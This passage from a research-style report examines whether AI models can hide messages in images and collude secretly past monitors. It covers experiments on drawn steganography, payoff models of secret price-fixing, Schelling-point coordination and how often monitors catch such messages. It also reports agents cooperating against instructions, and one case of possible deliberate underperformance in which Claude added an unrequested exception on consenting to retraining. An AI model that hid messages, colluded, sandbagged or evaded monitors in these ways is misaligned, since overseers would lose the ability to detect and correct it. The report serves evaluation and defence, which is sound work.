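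Fable announced success too early twice. In its first version, one figure had one line ending at its centre and the other had two, so a perceptron could distinguish them by counting the ends. Fable had mentioned this difference but had not recognised it as a flaw. In the second version, the figures had the same number of corners and the same total line length, but the pair of loops sat side by side with white space between them. When Steele asked how easy the figures were to tell apart by eye, Fable replied, "Trivially easy". In the third version, Fable wound the loops around each other in interlocking spirals and ran a script to confirm that no lines crossed.

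Fable found neither flaw by itself, but recognised each one once Steele pointed it out or asked about it. A sender working alone might have stopped at the first version.

Steele later asked whether some other visual puzzles that Fable had drawn worked on Fable itself. Fable already knew the answers, so it wrote a program to generate a new set with random answers, and checked those only after committing to its own. It counted two clouds of dots correctly, but wrongly judged two grey patches to be the same shade and two discs to be the same size. It said it had seen the differences but dismissed them because it recognised the pictures as famous illusions. A sender has a related problem, because it knows where the message is and so can't look at its picture as a newcomer would.

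Fable also matched three of five tangled lines to their correct ends and swapped the other two. It had given about 55 per cent confidence to its answer for that pair. That doubt was appropriate, but one case can't show that its forecasts are generally accurate.

Three new copies of the model then tried similar pictures without seeing the conversation. They had a programming tool for enlarging the image but used it to measure the image. They got every measurable item right, even distinguishing 18 dots from 17. On the tangled lines, the copy whose picture had 8 crossings got all five right, while those with 18 and 19 crossings got two and three right, respectively. Those two copies described their wrong answers using words such as "verified" and "consistent". A new copy with tools can therefore stand in for a monitor that measures pictures, but it is a poor substitute for a person who glances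 at them. Its confidence may also mislead the sender.

### Checking the code and checking the picture

Fable's second pair of figures passed its numerical checks but failed visually. A hidden message can fail in the same way if the sender checks the SVG source but not the rendered image.

The best way to establish that the encoding is correct is to apply the intended rule to the numbers in the source file. But a star in the lake picture could have the right coordinates and still sit behind a mountain or match the colour of the sky. A receiver with only a screenshot would then miss a letter, even though the source decodes perfectly. In Fable's tangle of lines, two curves had separate coordinates in the source but merged into one band in the rendered image, and enlarging the image 12 times didn't separate them.

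To check its image, the sender has to render the code and inspect the result at the size the receiver will get. Neighbouring letters in the starry lake are five units apart. If one unit is normally one pixel, shrinking the picture to an eighth of its width and height leaves them about 0.6 pixels apart and much harder to distinguish. *Claude Fable 5.2 for Designers* (Zieminski, 2026) reports that showing the model a single screenshot of its work fixes most mistakes.

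Some models may be able to judge part of a picture's appearance without rendering it. When Eam and Skye gave Astra the pixel values of a playing card, it identified the card, with the caveat that it hadn't rendered the image. Pixel values are easier to judge than SVG source in one respect, because software has already determined which shapes cover which.

### What people see and models miss

Looking at the rendered image helps a sender predict human reactions only if it sees what people see. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, tested this with 300 images, each containing two texts in the same place, one drawn in thin, sharp outlines (such as SORRY ROBOT) and the other in soft shading (such as HAPPY HUMAN). Ten people took part, two for each image. At 512 by 512 pixels, they read the outlined text 99.7 per cent of the time and the shaded text 96.3 per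 cent.

Six models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families usually read the outlined text, but none read the shaded text in more than 1 per cent of images, even when the prompt explained that there were two texts and how to find the second. Some models invented a second text when given this explanation. Gemini 3.6 Flash then returned an average of 1.87 texts per image, but got the shaded text right only 0.7 per cent of the time.

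If one of these models drew such an image and checked it for anything suspicious, it would probably find only the outlined text and conclude that the shaded message was well hidden, even though nearly everyone else could read it. If the model forecast a 5 per cent chance that a person would notice the message, and 96 per cent did, its Brier score would be about 0.87. A model could also make the opposite mistake. If it measured Fable's stars, it might find their regular spacing obvious, although most people would see only a night sky.

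Shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels removed the sharp outlines, and the models then read the shaded text 93.7 to 100 per cent of the time. A sender could therefore catch this mistake by checking its picture at several sizes. *SemVink* (2025), an earlier benchmark of 112 images with hidden content, also reported accuracy above 99 per cent after shrinking.

But shrinking doesn't always work. For *When MLLMs miss what humans read*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,076 images with text built into their broad patterns of light and dark. The images came from a content-moderation system and were mostly profile photos. On a scale where 100 is a perfect transcription, people scored 98.6, Claude Opus 5 scored 22.3 and Astra scored 8.3. Shrinking the images to an eighth of their width and height left both models' scores almost unchanged, and shrinking them to 40 by 40 pixels lowered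 both scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 18.2 to 44.9 at the smallest size. Peng and colleagues also tested models on hidden text from the *SemVink* benchmark, and no general-purpose model scored above 33.9 on the shrunken images. Differences in models, prompts or scoring may explain why this differs from the earlier result.

Training can remove much of this blind spot. In matched synthetic pictures, a simple classifier could detect hidden text from Qwen3.5-9B's internal image features with an AUROC of at least 0.956, so those features already contained information that the model's answers left out. Peng and colleagues trained the model using shrunken images and correct transcriptions, which raised its score on the original moderation images from 26.5 to 88.6. A sender with similar training might become much better at predicting what people will notice, even if its drawing didn't improve.

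## What the ability means for collusion between AI agents

To collude, an AI agent that can hide a message and tell when it has succeeded still needs a reason to send one and another agent to read it. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) describes when agents would have such a reason. It defines collusion as coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended, and secret collusion as collusion through hidden channels that look innocent.

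### Incentives under a monitor

In this threat model, several agents work on their own tasks and exchange messages while a monitor watches for unwanted behaviour. A weak monitor can only read the messages, but a strong one can also inspect each agent's internal state and run a copy of the agent to see what it would do. The agents may encrypt a message only if the monitor can decrypt it, so, like Simmons's prisoners, they can't hide anything from the monitor by openly encrypting it.

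Motwani and colleagues write each agent's objective as J = g + h, where g is the main goal and h covers the conditions on how the agent may pursue it. Consider two agents that set prices for rival shops. Here g is profit, and h is a penalty for fixing prices. Suppose each agent scores 10 by competing and 13 by fixing prices, and loses 8 if the monitor finds out:

| Strategy | g | h | J |
|---|---|---|---|
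| Compete | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Collude openly | 13 | −8 | 5 |
| Collude secretly | 13 | 0 | 13 |

Agents score best by colluding secretly whenever collusion helps with their main goal and they are penalised only if caught. Motwani and colleagues stress that this requires no "intent" to deceive. Training that rewards profit and punishes only visible price-fixing could by itself push agents towards secret collusion.

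The table assumes that nobody discovers the secret version. If the monitor discovers it with probability q, the expected score is 13 − 8q, so colluding scores higher than competing only if q is below 37.5 per cent. A monitor can therefore remove the incentive to collude without catching every case. The detection rate it needs depends on how much the agents gain by colluding and how large the penalty is.

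Simple learning programs can come to collude on prices without any explicit way to communicate, as Calvano and colleagues found in work cited by Motwani and colleagues. A covert channel is more useful when one agent knows something specific that the other needs, such as next week's price.

### What collusion through images would need

Suppose both shops post product pictures on the same marketplace, and one agent hides next week's price in its pictures. A price of up to four digits takes only about 13 bits (log₂ 10,000), and Fable's starry sky could hold up to 190, so capacity is not the obstacle. Five other conditions have to hold:

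| Condition | In the pricing example | Evidence from images |
|---|---|---|
| A motive | Both shops earn more if prices stay high | None, because researchers asked Fable for the messages |
| A suitable image channel | Each agent has a normal reason to post pictures that the other can see | Depends on the agent's tools and on what the website does to the file |
| A common scheme | Both agents treat the same feature of a picture as a number | Fable read 39 of its 50 pictures and Astra 44, with no prior agreement |
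| A receiver that looks | The rival's agent examines product pictures for hidden numbers | None, because researchers told the readers to look |
| A monitor that misses the message | The marketplace accepts the pictures as ordinary | None from the drawing experiment, which had no monitor |

The drawing experiment provides strong evidence about the common scheme but little evidence about the rest. Whether agents have an image channel depends mostly on how people deploy them, and an agent that never sees another agent's pictures has no such channel.

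### Agreeing without contact

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two hadn't agreed on a place or time and couldn't communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Many other places and times would work as well, but these stand out, and each person can expect the other to notice that. An option people choose for this reason is called a Schelling point, or focal point.

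Encoding letters as heights might be a Schelling point for copies of Fable, since 33 of its 50 drawings did so. If two instances choose independently and each picks height 66 per cent of the time, the chance that both pick it is

(33/50)² = 0.66² ≈ 0.44.

The two agents could also match on one of the other four families, which account for the remaining 17 drawings. The total chance of choosing the same family is between about 46 and 52 per cent, depending on how those 17 are divided. Two agents that picked among the five families at random would match 20 per cent of the time.

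Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use nearly the same calculation to estimate how often agents would choose the same scheme. They take a sample of n plans, of which m_a use scheme a, and count the pairs that match:

CI = Σ m_a(m_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

For height alone, this gives (33 × 32)/(50 × 49) ≈ 0.43, slightly lower than 0.44 because no drawing is paired with itself.

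These figures describe what Fable chose when nobody had asked it to match another instance. An agent that was trying to match should favour whatever it expects others to choose. Rippin and colleagues represent this with

P(a) = exp(C · S(a)) / Σ exp(C · S(b)),

where S(a) is how much scheme a stands out, the sum runs over all the schemes, and C is how strongly agents favour the ones that stand out. At C = 0 they choose at random, and as C grows they all converge on the most obvious scheme. If the other four families are equally common, doubling C raises height's share from 66 to about 94 per cent, and the chance that both instances choose it from 44 to about 88 per cent. So a modest effort to coordinate could make a large difference, though the doubling is only an illustration.

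If the receiver uses a fixed rule, the two agents have to agree not only on using height but also on which shapes to measure, what height stands for A, and how much height each later letter adds. If they matched on each of these three further choices 70 per cent of the time, they would agree completely only about 15 per cent of the time (0.44 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.15). Rippin and colleagues found much the same pattern in agents' plans for text, with considerable agreement on the broad type of scheme but little on every detail.

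### Why the two choices need not match

All of this assumes that the receiver decodes the picture with the rule it would have chosen as a sender. But the receiver can try one rule after another on the same picture. In Schelling's example of two people trying to meet in New York, this would be like one person standing still while the other walks round all the likely places.

If each agent picks one family of rules, the chance that they match is the sum of the squared shares, but if the receiver can try several families, the chance is the sum of those families' shares. Trying height alone would cover 66 per cent of Fable's drawings, and trying all five families would cover all of them. The receiver may still get a detail wrong, but it can usually tell, because the wrong rule produces gibberish.

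The reading results fit this explanation. Fable read 78 per cent of the pictures, but matching families could account for at most 52 per cent. Astra read even more, although it favoured other schemes. A low estimate of how often agents choose the same scheme is therefore only weak evidence that they can't read pictures like these.

Neural networks that hide one picture inside another show a similar effect. *Your Secrets Are Showing* reports that an independently trained decoder could reveal recognisable secrets in pictures from hiding networks not used in its training. Across 11 hiding models, each model's decoder also revealed some of what the others had hidden, though some decoders revealed much more than others. A monitor could also use these decoders.

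An agent that works out the scheme from the picture still can't get a key that way. Motwani and colleagues list what two agents must share for different kinds of steganography. The simplest kind needs a shared set of symbols and rules for encoding and decoding, which a reader might guess. The perfectly secure kind also needs a one-time pad, a string of random symbols that the agents use only once and can't work out from any picture. Agents with no prior contact are therefore mostly limited to schemes that a capable monitor could also solve.

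However, two copies of the same model can share habits that partly replace a key, as Gemini's use of word lengths did in text. This doesn't work if the monitor also runs a copy of the model.

### Knowing when to look

Agreeing that there is a message at all may be harder. Unlike the readers in the drawing experiment, the pricing agent isn't told to look for one. It sees thousands of product pictures and has no obvious reason to measure the height of the bottles in them.

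The sender can make up for this by repeating itself. Suppose it hides a price in each of its next 20 pictures, and the rival's agent closely examines one picture in 20 and can read the message in 78 per cent of those. The chance that it reads at least one message is about 55 per cent (1 − 0.961²⁰). After reading one, it can look for later messages in the same place, and the two agents have a working channel.

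Repetition also gives the monitor more chances to detect a message. If the monitor closely examines one picture in 100 and can read 88 per cent of those, it will find at least one of the 20 messages about 16 per cent of the time. With the earlier payoffs, the sender's expected gain of 0.55 × 3 = 1.65 would slightly exceed its expected penalty of 0.16 × 8 = 1.28. The agents have an advantage here only because the receiver examines these pictures five times as often as the monitor does, and a monitor that examined them equally often would remove it.

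### Could and would

Fable hid its messages because people asked it to, so people who doubt the risk of collusion can argue that the result doesn't show any inclination to collude. People who worry about collusion can accept this and still care about the result, because if Fable had been unable to hide messages, it couldn't have colluded that way, whatever its motives.

Rippin and colleagues' estimate of the risk partly supports both sides. They multiply the likelihood that an agent can implement a scheme, the likelihood that agents can coordinate on one, and the risk that the forbidden information does harm. If an agent certainly can't implement any scheme, the estimated risk is zero. But the estimate leaves out how likely agents are to try, so it describes the danger only from agents that are already trying to hide something.

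Even a small propensity to send hidden messages without instruction can matter if there are enough agents. Suppose agents try this in one task out of 10,000, the sender succeeds in hiding the message 80 per cent of the time, and the receiver finds and reads it 80 per cent of the time. Over a million tasks, they would exchange about 64 hidden messages. A propensity this low is hard to rule out by testing. If 1,000 trials produce no uninstructed hidden messages, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence.

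Multiplying the terms also assumes that they are independent, as Rippin and colleagues acknowledge, and they may well not be. A shared incentive that leads one agent to hide a message might also lead the other to look for one, in which case the product would underestimate how often collusion succeeds.

Inability is difficult to establish too, because a model can fail a test for reasons other than lack of skill. *StegoMemory* (2026) tested whether older models could hide short messages in text when asked. OpenAI's o3 hid the message correctly 49 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5 did so 51 per cent of the time. However, o3 refused 39 per cent of the requests and made mistakes in 12 per cent, while Qwen2.5 refused 8 per cent and made mistakes in 41 per cent. When they did try, o3 succeeded about 80 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5 about 55 per cent, a difference in skill that the overall success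 rates don't show.

Refusals aren't a good measure of propensity either. They show how a model responds when someone asks it to hide a message, whereas collusion would begin without such a request. Nobody asked the CycleGAN networks to hide data, and they did so because training rewarded the result. Propensity therefore depends partly on the situation, and the same model might never hide anything in one job but do so regularly in another that rewards it. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. Testing one model at a time could therefore miss the problem.

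Evidence from settings other than images makes it more plausible that agents would have a motive to collude. Rippin and colleagues found, as did Dineen, Ren and colleagues in *Despite Instructions* (2026), that agents can create hidden channels in text, sometimes without prior agreement and against their instructions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on separate tasks cooperated without permission in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that these agents often tried to help their peers but rarely reasoned about avoiding detection by people.

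OpenAI's own account confirms that a process encoded data in an image during the attack, but the same process also decoded it, so the image was used to move data, not to send another agent a hidden message. The incident shows that agents may cooperate against their instructions, and that they may use images to carry data without a person suggesting it. It doesn't show agents cooperating through messages hidden in images, and no published case appears to show an agent hiding such a message for another agent without being asked to.

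### Harmless uses of hidden data

Forbidding agents from hiding data in images at all would also rule out many legitimate uses. Google, for example, puts an invisible watermark called SynthID into pictures from its image generators so that software can later identify them as AI-made. MDWiki's *List of steganography techniques* describes how printers similarly mark each page with tiny yellow dots that record the printer's model and serial number and the time.

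Secrecy can also be legitimate. Jois and colleagues built Assemblage for people whose governments censor the internet, and Scientific American's *AI Could Smuggle Secret Messages in Memes* notes that perfectly secure steganography could benefit "spies and dissidents alike". A model that refused every request to hide a message could not help dissidents or someone making a picture puzzle for a birthday card.

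Watermarks also make a ban hard to enforce, because a detector may find hidden data without identifying its purpose. Suppose a website receives a million pictures, half with watermarks and ten with messages between agents. A perfect detector of hidden data would flag 500,010 pictures, and only about one in 50,000 of those would contain a message.

The website could do better if the companies that add watermarks let it read them, because it could then set aside every picture whose hidden data was a valid watermark. This works only if the watermark has no spare bits. Simmons's prisoners hid their plan in the bits that proved who had written the letter, and agents could do the same with a watermark. If a 64-bit watermark needs only 40 bits to identify the generator, an agent could use 13 of the other 24 to send next week's price.

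A narrower rule could forbid agents from passing undisclosed data to each other by any method, while still allowing watermarks and anti-censorship tools. Enforcing it would require evidence of a violation, but a perfectly secure hidden message leaves none in the image. Investigators might have to look for evidence in the agents' logs or behavior, such as two rival shops repeatedly raising their prices on the same day.

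## How to design a test that would settle the disagreement

The three views predict different results under conditions that Kezin and colleagues did not try. Their drawing experiment had no monitor and no shared key, and Fable could only write SVG. A better test would vary these conditions one at a time, so that any difference in results has one likely cause. Much of the method already exists in work on hidden text and engineered image steganography.

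### Payloads and instructions

Half of the payloads should be short sentences and half random strings of letters. People usually want to hide sentences, but a receiver may guess part of a sentence instead of reading it, as Gemini did with altered messages in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*. The payloads in that text study also came from a pool of 412 phrases. Identifying one of them takes at most log₂ 412 ≈ 8.7 bits, even if the phrase is 20 characters long, whereas 20 random letters contain 20 × log₂ 26 ≈ 94 bits.

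With random strings, a receiver without a key can no longer recognise the right rule by the English it produces. A simple remedy is to put the same five-letter word in front of every string and tell both the receiver and the monitor the word. If the receiver tries 1,000 wrong rules, the chance that any of them produces this word is about 1 in 12,000 (1,000/26⁵).

The evaluator then writes 100 everyday requests, such as "draw a harbour at dusk", and gives each one to two new sessions of the sender. One session hides a payload in the image and the other just draws the scene. Both use the same reasoning effort, and the same program converts every SVG file to a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel image. Without these precautions, a monitor might detect extra effort or a different file format instead of a message.

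The sender's prompt also needs to describe who will examine the image. The prompt in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, unlike the one Dellinger quotes, told the sender that a monitor should not be able to detect the message and that another instance of the same model should be able to decode it. A drawing test could use similar wording and add a description of the monitor's tools, which the sender needs in order to balance readability against secrecy.

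Four conditions would cover the main points of disagreement:

| | No shared key | Shared key |
|---|---|---|
| SVG only | Repeats the drawing experiment, with a monitor | Tests whether the sender can use a secret to keep the monitor out |
| Any published software | Tests whether the sender finds a method that a stranger can read | Tests whether the sender can choose and correctly run an engineered method |

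The key could be a string of random characters that only the sender and receiver see. Sharing a key might matter a lot, because the text senders in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* evaded the monitor only with extra help, such as an agreed scheme.

### Telling the sender's errors from the receiver's

When a message isn't recovered, the evaluator needs to know whether the sender or the receiver failed. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* is the best example of a test that can show this. The researchers collected 7,200 texts in which three models had to hide short phrases using one of six rules. A program given the right phrase then checked whether any of a fixed set of procedures could extract it from the text. In 168 cases, the program found a phrase that the receiver had missed, so it would have been wrong to count these as the sender's failures.

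The program was a weak point. At first it checked only for the forms that the rules suggested, and by that standard GPT-5.4-mini was the best sender, with the phrase verifiably present in 49.4 per cent of its texts, and Gemini was the worst, with 42.8 per cent. The researchers then noticed that Gemini often used word lengths or the first letters of words to represent the code. When they added six procedures for such patterns and checked the same texts again, Gemini's figure rose to 71.0 per cent and GPT-5.4-mini's only to 49.8, which reversed the ranking. Even the larger set of procedures could not account for 946 of the 4,821 messages that receivers had read correctly.

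In a drawing test, the evaluator can avoid much of this guesswork by asking the sender to write a short program that decodes the picture after finishing it. The evaluator keeps the program from the receiver and runs it on both the SVG file and the finished image. If the program works only on the file, something went wrong in the drawing, such as a star hidden behind a mountain. The program should also decode a second picture with a different payload, because otherwise it could simply contain the answer.

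The receiver's work also has two parts, measuring the picture and turning the measurements into text. GPT-5.4-mini extracted the hidden symbols exactly from only 29 of 72 Gemini texts, even with instructions on how to do it. When the researchers supplied the correct symbols, it reconstructed all 72 messages. So an evaluator should ask the receiver for its list of measurements along with its answer. The list would help show whether the receiver never measured the buildings or had a much smaller problem, such as measuring them all correctly and then numbering the alphabet from the wrong end.

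The main limitation of *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* for this question is that people supplied the encoding rules. The paper also covers only text, uses smaller models, and gives the monitor much less help than the receiver. The monitor saw the task and the text but not the rule, and rated the text's suspiciousness from 0 to 10.

### Choosing the monitors

The test needs several monitors, because a picture that fools one may not fool another. One must be a copy of the sender, given the receiver's tools and told to look for messages, to test the sceptics' claim that a monitor can read whatever a receiver without a key can. A model shown the picture without any hint represents routine screening. A statistical detector trained on pictures from the same sender might catch regularities that neither model looks for.

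*Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why the detector's training matters so much. It benchmarks seven methods for hiding pictures in pictures, five for hiding text in pictures, and eight detectors. The detectors were nearly perfect on the kinds of pictures and hiding methods they had trained on, but did far worse on unfamiliar ones. The hiding methods, particularly those for hiding pictures, held up much better than the detectors when the cover pictures changed.

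This imbalance favours a sender that invents its own scheme. An evaluator could estimate the imbalance by training one detector on a separate batch of the sender's pictures and another on pictures from different models. The gap between their detection rates would show how much training on the sender's own pictures improves detection.

Stego Battlefield can't answer the question by itself because people designed its hiding methods, which are algorithms and trained networks. It doesn't test whether a multimodal model can choose a scheme or whether a receiver can work it out. A detector that finds the faint pixel changes left by these networks might miss a sentence encoded in the building heights of a skyline.

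A monitor can also learn something about a payload without reading it exactly. *Your Secrets Are Showing* measures this for hidden pictures by using the attacker's blurry reconstruction to search a collection of candidates. The right candidate came first in more than half of the searches for six of the 11 hiding models when the secrets were sketches, and for seven when they were logos. In a drawing test, the evaluator could give the monitor all 100 payloads in random order and ask which one each picture contains. A random guess would be right 1 per cent of the time.

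Human viewers are a separate check, because people and models notice different things. Twenty people could each judge 30 pictures, looking at each for ten seconds, so that three people see each of the 200 pictures. Nobody should see both versions of the same scene, since comparing them would make the task easier than it is in practice.

### Controls

The ordinary pictures show how often monitors raise false alarms and how often a receiver that has been told to expect a message invents one. A few deliberately clumsy pictures, such as one with the payload in legible grey text, show whether monitors catch obvious signals. If a monitor misses those, its failure to flag the rest means little. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* validated its text monitor in much this way, by checking that it passed harmless texts and flagged conspicuous insertions.

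Swapping payloads tests whether the receiver's answer comes from the hidden code. The evaluator takes some of the successful pictures and moves the shapes that carry the code so they spell another picture's payload. A receiver that reads the shapes will return the new payload. If it still returns the old one, it must be getting the answer from elsewhere. For example, a sender that has to hide MEET AT THE HARBOUR might draw a harbour, and the receiver might guess the rest.

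Some receivers should get no instruction to look for a message. Asking them afterwards whether they noticed anything isn't enough, because pictures can influence models that never mention them. In *A Heart Means Recursion*, Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a simple programming problem that they could solve with either recursion, where a function calls itself, or a loop. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 always used a loop when given no picture, but always used recursion when shown a picture of a red heart and told to look at it. Pictures of random noise had no effect on either model, and written descriptions of the symbols had little effect.

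When Tartaglini and colleagues inserted symbols without comment, some of the symbols still raised the share of recursive solutions by up to 100 percentage points for Claude and up to 50 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's written reasoning never mentioned the pictures. A picture may therefore affect a receiver even if the receiver's output reports no message.

The evaluator can ask the uninstructed receiver a four-way multiple-choice question whose answer is hidden in the picture. The receiver should answer correctly about 25 per cent of the time with ordinary pictures, and more often if it picks up the message. The evaluator should also ask the monitor the same question, as in the steganographic gap that Anwar and colleagues define, because the sender might have hinted at the answer openly.

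### Measures

Exact recovery is the easiest measure to understand, but it scores a string with one wrong letter the same as a blank answer. Per-character recovery gives partial credit. For random strings, guessing gets about one letter in 26 right, or 3.8 per cent.

Per-character recovery can also mislead. Suppose the receiver measures every star perfectly but reads the alphabet backwards, with Z for A and Y for B. It gets every letter wrong, although its answer contains the whole message. Mutual information deals with this by measuring how much the receiver's reading Y reveals about the payload X:

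I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of letters, and p(x, y) is how often the true letter is x and the receiver reports y. If the letters are random, a perfect reading scores 4.7 bits per letter, as does one that always reverses the alphabet (Z for A, Y for B). Answers unrelated to the true letters should score zero.

Small samples inflate this figure. Fifty strings of 20 letters give 1,000 pairs of letters, spread over 676 possible combinations, so a receiver that guesses at random will seem to recover about half a bit per letter by chance. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) applies the Miller–Madow correction, a standard adjustment for this error, and compares bits instead of letters, which leaves far fewer combinations. Another option is to pair each reading with the wrong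 payload, repeat the calculation, and subtract the result.

The most useful measure of a monitor is its detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1 per cent. Many studies instead report AUROC, which averages over all thresholds, including those that produce too many false alarms for practical use. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, the monitor's AUROC was 0.98 for Gemini's texts that used word lengths and 0.72 for those that used the first letters of words. If the suspiciousness scores followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor limited to 1 per cent false alarms would catch about 72 per cent of the word-length texts but 7 per cent of the first-letter texts. The evaluator should set the threshold on a separate batch of ordinary pictures, or the false-positive rate will look lower than it is.

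Survival is the recovery rate after ordinary processing. The evaluator could shrink each picture to half its width and height, save another copy with typical JPEG compression, and give both to new receivers. Sun and colleagues found that processing by social media sites could destroy hidden payloads, although training the hiding networks on simulated compression partly overcame this. They also found that making a picture look unchanged was much easier than keeping its payload intact. In the software condition, a sender that knows about the compression could choose a method more likely to survive it.

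All of this can fit in one table with a row for each picture. Before anyone else sees the picture, the sender records in that row its forecasts of whether the receiver will recover the payload and whether the monitors and human viewers will notice it. The evaluator later grades these forecasts using the Brier score.

To measure capacity, the evaluator repeats the test with longer payloads, such as 40, 80 and 160 letters. Capacity under each condition is the largest payload that meets thresholds set in advance, for example at least 90 per cent recovery and at most 5 per cent detection at a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

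### A worked example

Suppose one condition produces these results, with 100 message-carrying pictures and 100 ordinary ones:

| Outcome | Pictures with a message | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver told to look returns the exact payload | 80 | not applicable |
| Receiver told to look reports some message | 90 | 3 |
| Receiver not told to look reports some message | 6 | 0 |
| Monitor flags the picture | 88 | 0 |
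| At least two of three people flag the picture | 5 | 4 |

The people can hardly tell the two groups apart, but the monitor seems excellent at it. The receiver recovers 46 of the 50 sentences and 34 of the 50 random strings, for a total of 80 payloads. If errors in the random strings are independent, the receiver gets about 98 per cent of their letters right (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). It probably scores higher on sentences partly because it can use its knowledge of English to correct errors.

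A message is covert if the receiver reads it and the monitor misses it. A published result should include the number of messages that meet both conditions, counted from the row for each picture. Separate totals for the receiver and the monitor don't show this number, because the receiver may have read anywhere from none to all 12 of the messages the monitor missed.

The 88 detections have a 95 per cent interval of about 80 to 93 per cent. The absence of false alarms is less impressive than it looks. If the true false-positive rate is f, the chance of seeing none in 100 ordinary pictures is (1 − f)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when

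f = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03,

so a rate of about 3 per cent is still compatible with the result. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 ordinary pictures without a false alarm. Ordinary pictures are cheap, so there is little reason to stop at 100.

### When messages are rare

Half of the pictures in the example contain messages, but real messages would presumably be much rarer. If b is the share of pictures with a message, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are real is

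d·b / [ d·b + f·(1 − b) ].

If a million pictures include 100 with hidden messages, or one in 10,000, a monitor that detects 88 per cent of messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary pictures would catch 88 messages and also flag 9,999 ordinary pictures. Only about 0.9 per cent of its flags (88 of 10,087) would be correct. At a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent, which is consistent with the worked example, the share would be about 0.3 per cent.

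For half of the flags to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 11,000. An evaluator would have to test around 34,000 ordinary pictures without a false alarm to confirm a rate that low.

The monitor is still useful because a flag can lead to a closer look instead of an accusation. At five minutes per picture, 35 copies of a model could examine the 10,087 flagged pictures in a day, while the full million would take about 3,500 copies. If the closer look has the same error rates as the receiver that was told to look, and its errors are independent of the monitor's, it would report messages in about 79 flagged pictures that contain one and 300 that don't, so about one report in five would be correct. A person could check those 379 pictures, particularly if the model also had to state the rule it used.

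### When a low score doesn't show inability

A high score proves that a sender can hide messages under the test's conditions. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model may have an ability that the prompt failed to bring out. Evaluators call bringing out an ability elicitation, and it can change a result greatly. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) reports an example from another area, in which a Qwen model had to detect whether someone had planted a concept in its earlier context. The model detected 0.3 per cent of the planted concepts at first, and 39.9 per cent after the prompt gave it accurate information about how AI introspection works. False positives rose by only 0.6 per cent.

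A model's ability to hide a signal may also depend on the visible task. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* tested whether models could carry out a hidden calculation inside an ordinary-looking answer. No frontier model managed this with schemes that work in any text. But when the visible task was to pack weighted items into a bag, which involves many arbitrary choices, GPT-5.5 got 92 per cent of the hidden calculations right, compared with 46 per cent when it had to answer without working anything out. An image test should therefore include both sparse scenes and scenes that involve many arbitrary choices, such as crowds and bookshelves.

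Prompting alone may also miss an ability that a little training would bring out. In the same study, a mid-sized Qwen model learned to hide given values in text almost perfectly within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A reasonable plan for images is to let the sender practise on separate payloads, with feedback on which ones the receiver read and which ones the monitor caught, then stop the practice before the real test.

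Refusals should be reported separately. Claude models refused the main prompts in that study, so the researchers left those models out, but the bag-packing prompts did not lead to refusals. An evaluator could likewise describe the drawing task as a picture puzzle, a watermark or a security test. Comparing results across these descriptions would also show whether the sender performs differently when it thinks it is being tested. A model that hides messages well for a picture puzzle and badly for a security test may be reacting to the stated purpose, although the different wording could have changed the task in other ways.

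A sender might also accept the task and deliberately do it badly. *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (Lundqvist, 2026) describes a possible case from ordinary research. Lundqvist asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write training documents that would make a model's acceptance of human correction believable even in extreme cases. Claude's instructions for generating the documents included an exception for changes that a model found abhorrent, which Lundqvist had not requested. The training then failed to produce consent to retraining, although it worked for other beliefs. This is one user's anecdote, and Claude may have added the exception out of habit. But it shows why deliberate failure is hard to detect, since from the results alone the technique appeared not to work.

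To check the sending model's drawing skill separately, the evaluator can ask it to draw a sky with 40 stars at listed heights, without mentioning a message. If the model places 99 per cent of the stars correctly in this task but only 80 per cent when the heights spell a sentence, poor drawing can't explain the difference. The model may be deliberately underperforming, or it may have trouble converting letters to heights. Supplying the converted heights along with the sentence would help to separate these explanations.

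In a December 2026 proposal, *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*, Shiromani aims to find out whether a model can reason covertly in text, which would undermine monitoring of its written reasoning. Transfer learning means that training on one task changes how well a model does on another task or how quickly it learns that task. An ability that doesn't show in a model's answers might still show in how it responds to training.

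A version for images might compare two models that both score 10 per cent on the drawing test. The evaluator trains each model on a related task, such as encoding letters in bar charts, then tests both again on covert pictures. If one rises to 70 per cent and the other stays at 10, the first probably had most of the necessary skills already. But it might never have hidden a message before, because the training could have taught it a skill it lacked. The evaluator also needs to be able to train the models, which outsiders often cannot do with commercial ones.

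A failure to transfer would be weak evidence of inability. In the text experiments, models that had learned to hide given values, or to reason in an undisguised code, didn't learn to reason covertly as a result. Drawing a bar chart and hiding one in a skyline may also be less closely related skills than they seem.

### Results that would favour each view

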